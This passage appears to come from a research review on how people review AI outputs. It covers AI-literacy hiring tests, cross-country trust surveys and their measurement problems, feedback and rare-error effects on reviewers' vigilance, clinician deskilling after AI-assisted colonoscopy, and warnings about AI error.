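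The odds that someone had tried one of the other tools fell by about a third for each standard deviation increase in tested literacy. The link with using writing assistants was much weaker and statistically significant only with some choices of control variables. People who knew less about AI had tried more kinds of product, but they didn't clearly use chatbots more often. Careless answers could explain part of this, since someone who clicks at random will do badly on the test and report using unusual tools. Tully and colleagues screened participants with an attention check, which should have removed some careless respondents.

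People may not report their use accurately either. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the gap between expected and actual use was widest for the easy versions of tasks. People predicted they would use AI 20 percent of the time on these, while others used it 38 percent of the time. An applicant may remember asking a chatbot to draft a report but forget asking it to add two numbers. Software logs would give a better count, but they wouldn't show whether the person had checked the answers.

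### What a hiring test should contain

A hiring test should avoid questions like the two in the aircraft experiments' quiz, because an applicant could learn both answers in five minutes and still believe that a confident output is usually right. In one question, people pick true statements about AI, such as that machine learning is a type of AI. In the other, they identify the types of AI, and the correct answer is supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning.

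A better test would ask about the mistakes a reviewer has to find. For a benefits office, it might include questions like these:

| What to test | Example |
|---|---|
| How the system fails | A summary of a claimant's file gives a page number for every statement, and all the pages exist. What could still be wrong? |
| What its scores mean | The system is 90 percent confident in each of 200 recommendations, and its confidence is accurate on average. About how many are wrong? |
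| What it can't see | The system reads only last month's payslip. Which of these four claims needs more evidence? |
| What to check first | Here are a recommendation and the claimant's file. You have time to verify two statements. Which two, and where would you look? |
| Knowing one's own limits | How many of the questions above did you answer correctly? |

(The answer to the second question is 20.) The last question lets the employer compare each applicant's estimate with their actual score, which would reveal the overconfidence that Fernandes and colleagues found. The fourth question is the closest to the work itself. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* calls for tests that separate what people know from how they feel about AI, how competent they think they are and how they manage their use of AI. If the employer also asks how often applicants use AI, it should record the answer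 separately from the score.

Questions about AI's failures may measure much the same thing as questions about its technology. Tully and colleagues found that scores on technical understanding, limitations and ethics were highly correlated, and that each gave much the same result. Scores on their 17-question test also correlated at 0.51 with general knowledge, such as history and biology. An employer that already tests general ability may therefore learn less from an AI test than it expects.

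An office can find out by giving the test to its current reviewers and comparing their scores with their discernment in a seeded-error test. With only 30 reviewers, a correlation would have to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so a small office would do better to pool its results with other offices that use the same system. Until someone has done this, it is reasonable to use the test to decide what a new reviewer needs to learn, but not to reject candidates.

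## Recruiting reviewers in different countries and cultures

Surveys of how much people trust AI are a poor guide to what they do with its outputs. In surveys, 79 percent of Nigerians say they are willing to trust AI systems, compared with 25 percent of Finns, but this is weak evidence that an organisation's reviewers in Nigeria would accept AI outputs more readily than its reviewers in Finland.

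### What the surveys found

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They asked how willing people were to trust AI, for instance by relying on its output or sharing personal information with it. In emerging economies, such as India and Brazil, 57 percent were willing, compared with 39 percent in advanced economies. Some countries were exceptions. In Norway, an advanced economy, 54 percent were willing, compared with 41 percent in Poland, an emerging one.

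The same team had surveyed 17 of these countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. By 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI had fallen from 52 to 43 percent, and the share worried about it had risen from 49 to 62 percent. Willingness fell most in Japan, from 43 to 21 percent. Over the same period, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54 to 67 percent.

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people became more realistic about AI as they used it and saw its mistakes. That may be right, but they surveyed different people each time, so they couldn't check whether the people who lost trust were the ones who had used AI most. In the 2024 survey, people who used AI more frequently also trusted it more (r = 0.48).

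The decline may not have continued everywhere. In a Danish survey, the share of people with a positive attitude towards AI rose from 37 percent in 2024 to 46 percent in 2026 (cited in Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026, *Uneven Use, Similar Trust*).

Everett and colleagues describe a review by Dang and Li (2025) that put results from more than 500 studies in 62 countries on a scale from 0 to 100. National averages ran from 47 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia. Yet Spain was among the most trusting advanced economies in the Melbourne survey, with 51 percent willing to trust AI. The review had only eight Spanish studies, which may partly explain the conflict. It also covered different uses of AI in different countries. For example, many of the Indian studies were about shopping, and many of the American ones were about healthcare.

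Tampere University's *New study examines trust in artificial intelligence and its developers* describes a 2024 survey of 11,259 people in twelve countries. People who had enjoyed using AI, or had felt a connection with it, trusted it more in every country. Feelings of competence and autonomy, and confidence in using AI, predicted trust less consistently. A questionnaire that predicts reviewers' trust in AI at one office may therefore fail to predict it at an office in another country.

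### Why countries might differ

Dang and Li attribute the differences partly to cultural values such as a society's discomfort with ambiguity (uncertainty avoidance) and its acceptance of unequal power (power distance). People who dislike ambiguity might be wary of a system nobody can fully explain, while people used to hierarchy might defer to a system as they would to a manager.

Geert Hofstede, the psychologist whose country scores popularized both terms, rated Romania high on both values and Denmark low on both. Yet Romanians and Danes report about the same trust in AI. In Romania, a dislike of ambiguity may lower trust while respect for authority raises it. But if the two values can cancel out like this, they can explain almost any result after the fact, and an employer can't use them to predict trust.

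Another proposed explanation is trust in other people, which tends to be higher in collectivist societies. Some psychologists think trust in machines grows out of trust in people, but among individuals the two are only moderately related. Trust in people is also difficult to compare across countries. According to Lucau and colleagues, Danes' average rating of how far they trust others fell from 8.3 out of 10 in 2013 to 5.5 in 2018. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, marks a break in that series, so a change in how it collected the answers may explain much of the fall.

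Trust in government has mixed support. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a study in Taiwan in which low trust in government and business went with low trust in AI. Denmark and Romania don't fit that pattern, as these figures collected by Lucau and colleagues show:

| Share of people who | Denmark | Romania |
|---|---|---|
| Tend to trust their national government | 59% | 31% |
| Are willing to trust AI | 41% | 45% |
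| Think current laws and safeguards for AI are adequate | 36% | 47% |
| See robots and AI at work positively | 86% | 55% |
| Used generative AI in the past three months (Eurostat) | 48% | 18% |
| Use any AI at least every few months (Melbourne survey) | 57% | 62% |

The two findings may both be true. Within a country, people who distrust the government may also distrust AI, even if overall trust in AI isn't lower in countries where people trust the government less.

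Confidence in how governments and companies handle AI seems to matter more than general trust in government. It was the strongest predictor of trust in AI in a statistical model of the Melbourne data, where people one standard deviation higher in this confidence were 0.62 standard deviations higher in trust in AI. However, the two are close to being the same thing, because believing that companies will use AI in the public's interest and that the law makes it safe is a large part of trusting it.

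Exposure to AI doesn't reliably raise trust either. The share of Danes using generative AI privately rose from 33 to 62 percent between October 2023 and December 2025, while an index of their trust in AI stayed low. The comparison in the table also depends heavily on the question asked, since Danes are far ahead on one measure of use and slightly behind on the other.

In Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, Nicole Gillespie attributes the higher trust in emerging economies to the greater benefits and opportunities that AI offers people there. Her survey is consistent with this. In emerging economies, 82 percent of people had experienced or observed benefits from AI, compared with 65 percent in advanced economies. Employees in emerging economies were also more likely to think that AI would create more jobs than it eliminated (39 percent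 against 23). Fear of losing jobs might also help explain why Qin and colleagues found more appreciation of AI in countries with low unemployment.

This explanation fits the broad pattern best, but the only evidence for it is correlations between answers to the same questionnaire. People who feel good about AI may give favourable answers to all the questions about its benefits, its effect on jobs and its trustworthiness.

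### Why the comparisons are fragile

Everett and colleagues warn that the results of cross-cultural surveys can depend on who took part, how people tend to answer questionnaires, and whether the questions mean the same thing everywhere.

The Melbourne researchers used online panels, which in emerging economies tend to attract people who are younger, richer, more urban and better educated than the population. In their Indian sample, 87 percent had a university degree. Across the whole survey, 52 percent of graduates were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 percent of other people. Suppose that only 15 percent of Indian adults have a degree. If the 13-point difference also holds within India, a sample with the right share of graduates would report less trust by:

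(0.87 − 0.15) × 13 = about 9 percentage points

That would reduce India's figure from 76 to about 67 percent, still far above the average for advanced economies. Gillespie and colleagues also found that the differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education. But they don't report adjusting for income, which was more strongly linked to trust. And no adjustment can show how people who never join online panels would have answered.

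A response style is a habit of answering that has nothing to do with the question. Some people avoid committing themselves and choose the middle of a scale, while others prefer to agree. Suppose that 100 people in each of two countries feel exactly the same about AI. In country A, half of those with a mild opinion choose the middle answer. In country B, half of those with no opinion choose "somewhat willing":

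| Answer | True feelings in both countries | Answers in country A | Answers in country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly unwilling | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Somewhat unwilling | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Neither | 20 | 35 | 10 |
| Somewhat willing | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Clearly willing | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Total willing to trust AI** | **40** | **30** | **50** |

A newspaper could report that trust in AI is 20 points higher in country B than in country A when there is no difference. That false gap would be slightly larger than the 18-point gap between emerging and advanced economies.

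Response style probably doesn't explain the whole gap in the Melbourne survey, though. In this example, the average answers differ by only 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. In the survey, the national averages come to about 4.5 in emerging economies and 3.8 in advanced ones, a difference of more than 0.6. Response habits would have to be much stronger than in the example to produce a difference that large.

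Translation can cause a similar problem. A simple model of how someone answers a question about trust is:

answer = a + b × trust + chance

Here a is the average answer from people with a trust of zero, and b is how strongly trust affects the answer. A scale has measurement invariance if a and b are the same in every country, so that equally trusting people give the same answers on average. If a translator turns "willing to rely on" into a milder phrase, closer to "happy to use", a goes up and the country seems more trusting. If b differs, researchers also can't safely compare how strongly trust is linked to other things, such as age or income.

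Gillespie and colleagues had professionals translate the survey and others translate it back, which should catch the worst mistakes. They also report that answers within each scale were consistent, but people can answer a mistranslated scale consistently. They mention no test of measurement invariance in their methods appendix. Such tests are uncommon. Everett and colleagues list twelve scales for trust in AI and mention a test for only one. Even a good test can miss a habit that raises every answer by the same amount, because it works by finding questions that behave differently from the rest.

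*Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) called for uniform measures, noting that cultural differences in trust were not well understood. The conflicting results for Spain suggest that they still are not.

### From reported trust to reliance

A difference in trust might not change how people review AI outputs, even if it is measured perfectly. Everett and colleagues describe a 2026 preprint by Scott Claessens and others in which people from several cultures received moral advice from AI systems and from humans. Participants reported trusting the AI advisers less, but changed their judgements about as much after AI advice as after human advice.

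But the comparison was between AI and human advisers, not between countries. It also can't show who relied on the advice too much, because moral questions have no agreed right answers. People don't always report trusting AI less than humans. In Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025), 54 percent of people across the countries surveyed trusted AI not to discriminate, while 45 percent trusted other people not to.

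Conversely, two countries can have similar overall trust for different reasons. Everett and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liu, Kirshner and Lim that found similar levels of trust in algorithms in the United States and India. Americans trusted algorithms less if they worried that an algorithm would overlook what was distinctive about them. Among Indians, familiarity with the algorithm mattered more. In the Melbourne survey, however, 76 percent of Indians and 41 percent of Americans were willing to trust AI, so the size of the gap depends on the study.

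If reviewers have concerns like these, two offices could reject the same number of correct outputs for different reasons, and so need different remedies. An American benefits officer might overrule a sound recommendation because they suspect the system ignored the claimant's circumstances. Showing them which circumstances it took into account might help. An Indian officer who was merely unfamiliar with the system might need more practice with it.

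Employees in the Melbourne survey also reported how often they checked AI output, considered its limitations and evaluated it critically. Those who trusted AI more at work reported doing this less (standardised coefficient −0.24), and those with higher AI literacy reported doing it more (0.41). Both trust and self-reported literacy were higher in emerging economies, where higher trust would predict less checking and higher literacy would predict more. The survey gives no clear reason to expect reviewers there to check less than reviewers elsewhere. Employees' reports of their own checking may also be wrong.

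A better test would give reviewers in several countries the same correct and incorrect outputs, then compare how many they accept and how well they tell the correct ones from the incorrect ones. Such an experiment seems feasible, since people in nine countries completed Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task.

### What an employer can infer from an applicant's nationality

Suppose that an employer picks one applicant at random from an emerging economy and one from an advanced economy, and that their attitudes match the Melbourne percentages:

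only the first is willing to trust AI: 0.57 × 0.61 = 35 percent

only the second is willing: 0.43 × 0.39 = 17 percent

both give the same answer: 48 percent

An employer who assumed the first applicant was more trusting would be right in about a third of pairs. In one pair out of six, the second applicant would be more trusting.

Nationality predicts reliance even more weakly than it predicts trust. With equal numbers of applicants from each group, the correlation between group and willingness to trust is about 0.18. In the flood-barrier experiment, trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance with a coefficient of 0.21. If both figures apply to reviewers, and nationality affects reliance only through trust, the correlation between nationality and reliance would be about 0.18 × 0.21, or 0.04. Hiring only from advanced economies would then raise the team's catch rate by about 0.6 percentage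 points, if reviewers who rely less on AI catch correspondingly more errors and catch rates vary by 15 percentage points, as in the earlier questionnaire example.

Culture could affect reliance without affecting trust. For example, junior staff in some offices might be reluctant to contradict a system their manager chose. That would matter a great deal to an employer, but none of these surveys measured it.

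People who apply for review work also differ from others in their country. *Trust in AI among Middle Eastern CS Students* (2026) surveyed computing students in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan. Only 42 percent agreed that they trusted the AI system overall, and they agreed least with accepting its outputs unchecked. In the Melbourne survey, 62 percent of Saudis were willing to trust AI. The questions differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but an employer hiring Saudi programmers would be unwise to rely on the national figure. Among the students, women trusted AI significantly less than men in Saudi Arabia but not in Kuwait or Jordan, so a gender difference found in one country may not hold in its neighbours.

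Across the Melbourne survey, 69 percent of people with high incomes were willing to trust AI, compared with 32 percent of those with low incomes. That gap is twice as large as the one between emerging and advanced economies, but it would not be a good reason to choose reviewers by income.

Many countries forbid employers to select by national origin, and these figures don't justify doing so. An employer with offices in several countries can instead give reviewers in every office the same seeded-error test in their working language. If one office accepts more errors, the employer should compare workloads, targets and access to evidence before blaming culture, because these conditions often differ between offices and are easier to change.

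## How reviewers change on the job: feedback, rare errors and lost skill

Two reviewers with the same attitudes, ability and background can end up treating the same system very differently, because the work changes how people check. Much depends on how often the AI is wrong and whether anyone tells the reviewers when it is. Reviewers may also lose skills they no longer practise. Employers can change these conditions more easily than they can change a reviewer's personality.

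### Learning whether the AI was right

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Cameron Jones and colleagues gave an AI assistant a fixed track record and tested whether people adjusted to it. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with the assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The instructions included a warning that the assistant might not always be correct.

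In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the person's answer. The table shows how many people then switched to its answer.

| Experiment and final question | Feedback after each conversation | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the person was unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
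| 2: the person was unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: the person was sure, and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: the person was sure, and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: the person was sure, and right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

People who got feedback followed an assistant with a good record far more than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38 and 48 percent could easily be chance. The third experiment gives the best evidence because the researchers randomly chose which of its 420 students got feedback.

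Feedback didn't fully stop people from following a bad assistant. In the first experiment, 61 percent switched to its answer even though they had just learned that it had been wrong four times in a row.

Feedback about a good assistant may have made people more likely to accept its errors. In the third experiment, the assistant's last answer was always wrong. Of the people who knew it had been right four times, 67 percent gave up their own correct answer, compared with 38 percent of those who had no feedback. Jones and colleagues don't test this comparison, but with roughly 50 people in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Knowing how good the assistant usually was didn't help people recognise when it was wrong. If a system is right 99 times in 100, accurate feedback will mostly reassure the reviewer.

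Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI and lose it only when they see evidence of error. In the fourth experiment, 83 percent of people who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation switched to its answer, compared with 50 percent for a human adviser. A perfect record raised the AI's figure only to 90 percent, and that rise wasn't significant. The gap between 67 and 38 percent suggests that confirmed successes can still add some trust, at least on questions where people start out confident.

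Some people without feedback did resist false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, they switched to a true answer 81 percent of the time and to a false one 48 percent of the time. But resisting false claims didn't make them warier of the assistant by the fifth conversation. A reviewer could likewise catch several errors without concluding that the system is unreliable, unless someone confirms that they were errors.

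Personality mattered much less than feedback. Across the first three experiments, people one standard deviation higher in need for cognition switched about 4 percentage points less often. This was the clearest link with any trait on the researchers' persuasion questionnaire, and self-rated expertise in the subject didn't help. In the third experiment, feedback reduced the share of people who followed the always-wrong assistant by 27 percentage points.

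Many reviewers get little feedback, and what they get can be lopsided. A benefits officer who wrongly refuses a claim may hear about it on appeal, but few people appeal against money they shouldn't have received. (Hearing about one bad miss can also push people into rejecting good outputs, as Dietvorst's forecasters did.)

Telling reviewers how accurate the system is overall may partly substitute for feedback on each case. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people read game-show transcripts and judged who was lying. With advice from a poor AI system, they did worse than they could have done alone, but they recovered once they learned how effective the AI was. An organisation that audits a sample of outputs could give reviewers such a figure even if it can't tell them the right answer to each case.

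### Giving up on "I don't know"

An unsure reviewer can often refer a case to someone else, but only if they recognise that they're unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

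In one experiment, people declined to answer 44 percent of the questions without AI and 3 percent with access to it. In the other four, they declined 17 to 36 percent without AI and 1 to 6 percent with it. When no money was at stake, people answered 27.5 percent of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2 percent with it. Some people with AI must therefore have abandoned answers they would have got right, in addition to giving wrong answers where they would otherwise have said "I don't know". In the experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

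Three of the experiments also tested incentives. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, so answering made sense only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. With money at stake, the share of questions that people with AI answered correctly was 5 to 7 percentage points higher. They also asked for the AI's advice less often when it was optional. But they still declined to answer no more than 8 percent of the questions.

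This was expensive for them. In the first of the incentive experiments, people with AI got 17 percent of the questions right and declined 2 percent, which leaves 81 percent wrong:

with AI: (0.17 × 10) − (0.81 × 10) = −6.4 cents per question

without AI: (0.33 × 10) − (0.46 × 10) = −1.3 cents per question

Both groups would have done better to decline everything, but the group with AI lost about five times as much.

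The last experiment most resembles review work, because the AI's answer appeared automatically with every question. People with AI declined to answer 1 percent of the questions, or 7 percent when money was at stake. People without AI declined 35 percent, or 39 percent when money was at stake.

Organisations wouldn't knowingly use an AI that is nearly always wrong, and when an AI is usually right, it makes sense for people to say "I don't know" less often. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether a reliable system reduces these answers to the same degree. Still, if reviewers refer fewer cases to a supervisor after an office introduces AI, the manager shouldn't assume that the cases have become clearer.

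### When a system almost never fails

Someone who has checked 200 outputs and found no errors has less reason to look hard at the next one. People in Singh's flight simulator caught fewer failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied, and Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh reported the same pattern in another paper in 1993. One explanation is that people checking a steady system come to expect that they will find nothing, while periods of lower reliability remind them why they check.

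Reviewers may also make less effort when the AI is highly reliable. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with AI of different quality. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and didn't improve with practice. Those whose AI was only 75 percent accurate stayed more alert and got better at working with it. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* explains this with a model in which people have less incentive to make an effort as the AI becomes more accurate.

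Paying reviewers to stay careful gets harder for the same reason. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an employer pays an officer an amount w for each decision that turns out to be right. Careful checking costs the officer effort worth c and catches every error, and the system is wrong with probability e. Checking is worth the officer's while only if:

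w − c > w × (1 − e), which means w > c ÷ e

If the effort of checking is worth 50 cents, the officer must be paid more than $5 per decision when one output in ten is wrong, $50 when one in 100 is wrong, and $500 when one in 1,000 is wrong. Paying only for errors caught would be far cheaper, because the employer would seldom pay, but it would encourage reviewers to reject anything doubtful. The calculation exaggerates the problem, since many people check carefully out of professional pride or concern for the claimant.

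### Why people miss rare errors

Motivated people also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of bags. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports the results of a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. The last column below is calculated from those results.

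| Displays containing a target | Targets missed | Misses per 1,000 displays |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they secretly added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1 percent of the mammograms showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 test cases in a laboratory, where half of them showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic but only 12 percent of the same cancers in the laboratory. In the laboratory, all six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

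The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. Evans and colleagues reasonably argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, but clinical work also has interruptions and time pressure that a laboratory session may lack.

The change was mostly in the radiologists' threshold for calling a case suspicious. They flagged 20 percent of healthy cases in the clinic and 27 percent in the laboratory. The criterion c, calculated from these averages, is about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, which means they were more reluctant to flag a case in the clinic. Their d-prime was also lower there (1.4 compared with 1.8), but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

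People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites research in which people inspected less of a display before deciding it contained no target.

When errors are rare, it is often sensible for reviewers to require stronger evidence before rejecting a recommendation. Suppose wrong recommendations look odd ten times as often as right ones. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, an odd-looking one has about a 53 percent chance of being wrong. If one in 100 is wrong, that chance is about 9 percent, so a reviewer who rejects an odd-looking recommendation will usually be mistaken. The reviewer may still need to investigate it, because a missed error can do much more harm than an unnecessary check.

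### What happens as the AI improves

Better AI makes each remaining error harder to catch. Reviewers have less reason to expect errors when they are rare, and those that remain are probably subtler, since developers tend to fix obvious ones first. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) concludes that verifying output can take more effort when the output is highly accurate, and adds that even motivated reviewers have limited capacity.

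Better AI can still let fewer errors through. In Wolfe's figures, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, but far fewer in total. If review of AI outputs followed the same pattern, cutting the error rate from 10 to 1 percent would reduce missed errors from 16 to 3 per 1,000 outputs. But an organisation may respond to the improvement by using the AI for more work. With ten times as many outputs, reviewers would miss 30 errors, nearly twice as many as before the improvement.

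These figures come from people searching pictures. Reviewing a benefits recommendation may require comparing documents or noticing that something is absent, so the size of the effect could differ. But people's reasons for raising their threshold and stopping early would also apply to text.

Adding reviewers may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51 percent of the cancerous ones on average, and the majority vote of seven students missed even more. A majority vote helps only if each person is more likely than not to be right, and here most students made the same kind of mistake.

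The same researchers then ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. In the real work, 20 percent of the cells were cancerous. People also got feedback on images with known answers, which were mixed in with the real work, and the researchers varied how many of these feedback images showed a cancerous cell. People missed fewer cancerous cells in the real work when half the feedback images showed one than when only 20 percent did. Besides testing reviewers of AI outputs, seeded errors might also help them miss fewer real errors.

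The improvement may come with more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's team tried, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only one, adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback, increased the detection of rare targets, and false alarms rose too. It seems to have made people more willing to report a target, but not necessarily better at spotting one.

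### Whether reviewers lose the skill they need

A reviewer who no longer does the task alone may also get worse at it. This matters most when the AI misses something, because the reviewer then has to find it without help. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. Colonoscopists look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and the AI marks possible ones on the screen.

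Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study of four centres that introduced AI in late 2021 but continued to do some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted procedures from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 points). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

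Zhou points out several weaknesses in the study. The patients before and after the change differed in sex and in how many had sedation, and adjusting for known differences can't remove unknown ones. Chance alone may not have decided who had a colonoscopy without AI after the change. The study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. Detection of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal variation or other trends could explain the fall, and that its search found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI.

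In the journal letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the fall as "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors may practise spotting growths less and pay more attention to other parts of the procedure, such as inspecting blind spots. They don't think this is harmful as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI fails or misleads. This is plausible, but the study didn't show that doctors had improved at anything else. The Polish researchers replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses, and pointed to similar findings about pilots, whose manual flying skills have suffered from heavy use of automation.

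A larger Norwegian study found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
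| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian confidence interval includes anything from a fall to about 23 percent to a rise to about 31 percent, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one is still possible. The studies also tested different situations, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Even so, that recovery would be of little help to an organisation whose reviewers use AI every day.

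They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI didn't decline, and doctors who already found many adenomas kept improving. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring. But doctors gain experience over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the AI.

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while the AI was on, but once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each procedure, detection was not measurably better afterwards than before (odds ratio 1.03). Several of the doctors did few procedures in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest lasting benefit.

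Beginners who work with AI from their first day might never acquire the skill. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and raises the question of when the lawyer would stop noticing a strategic omission. Nobody has measured this for lawyers or benefits officers. An employer could find out by having reviewers decide some cases without the AI and recording those results separately, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend for hospitals.

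## Which training, warnings and interface changes help, and whom

An organisation can try to change how its existing reviewers review. The cheapest measure is an on-screen reminder that the AI makes mistakes, and the most ambitious is software that gives each reviewer a different kind of help. Most experiments on these measures count how many wrong outputs people accept, but far fewer also count how many correct ones they reject.

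### Telling reviewers that the AI makes mistakes

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) gave 175 university students a task they could easily do alone. The students looked at pictures of tissue and diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI system recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 samples. It was right on 50 and wrong on 10, and all 10 had 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light ones.

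Before starting, some students read that 20 percent of the recommendations were wrong, others read that 80 percent were correct, and the rest read nothing about accuracy. Two more experiments, with 198 and 243 adults, tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

The table compares the samples the AI got wrong with their mirror images, which it got right. The d-prime and c values follow from these averages.

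| Experiment and message | Wrong recommendations followed | Right recommendations rejected | d-prime | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% are wrong" | 13% | 7% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| 1: "80% are correct" | 20% | 6% | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 1: nothing | 29% | 5% | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 6% | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 6% | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 5% | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 3% | 2.3 | 0.7 |

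People who were warned were more willing to reject a recommendation in all three experiments, but they were better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones in only two. The third experiment used exactly the same warning as the second and found no significant effect while the AI was on. Averaging the results of the second and third experiments suggests that the general warning prevents people from following about 9 in every 100 wrong recommendations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 1 to 16.

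Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy rate. The evidence for this is weak, because students who read "20% are wrong" did not differ significantly from those who read "80% are correct". Vicente and Matute also cite experiments by Kim and Song in which people accepted less of an AI's advice after seeing a performance figure, regardless of its wording.

The warning may have worked by keeping students from gradually agreeing with more of the recommendations. It can't have worked mainly by giving them information they lacked, because students who read nothing about accuracy later guessed that 22 percent of the recommendations had been wrong, close to the true 17 percent. But those students followed more of the wrong recommendations in the second half of the task than in the first, while the students who read "20% are wrong" stayed about as cautious as they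 had begun. The task had only 60 samples, so it can't show whether a message read on a reviewer's first day would still work months later.

In the third experiment, people working without the AI made about two errors in 60 samples, while people working with it made about four, whether or not they had read the warning.

People also varied widely around these averages. In the first experiment's uninformed group, the standard deviation in how often people followed wrong recommendations was 37 percentage points. If everyone had been equally likely to follow them, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 14 points. Many people must have followed almost none of the wrong recommendations, while a minority followed most of them. A warning can do much good only if it works on that minority. People who followed more wrong recommendations also tended to report more trust in medical AI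 afterwards (correlations of 0.35 to 0.42), but Vicente and Matute didn't test whether the warning worked better or worse on them.

### More checking without better decisions

A warning can also make people check more without improving their decisions. In an experiment reported in *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, mostly students, used a hiring dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The dashboard rated each applicant's suitability, but for each job it overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. People could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

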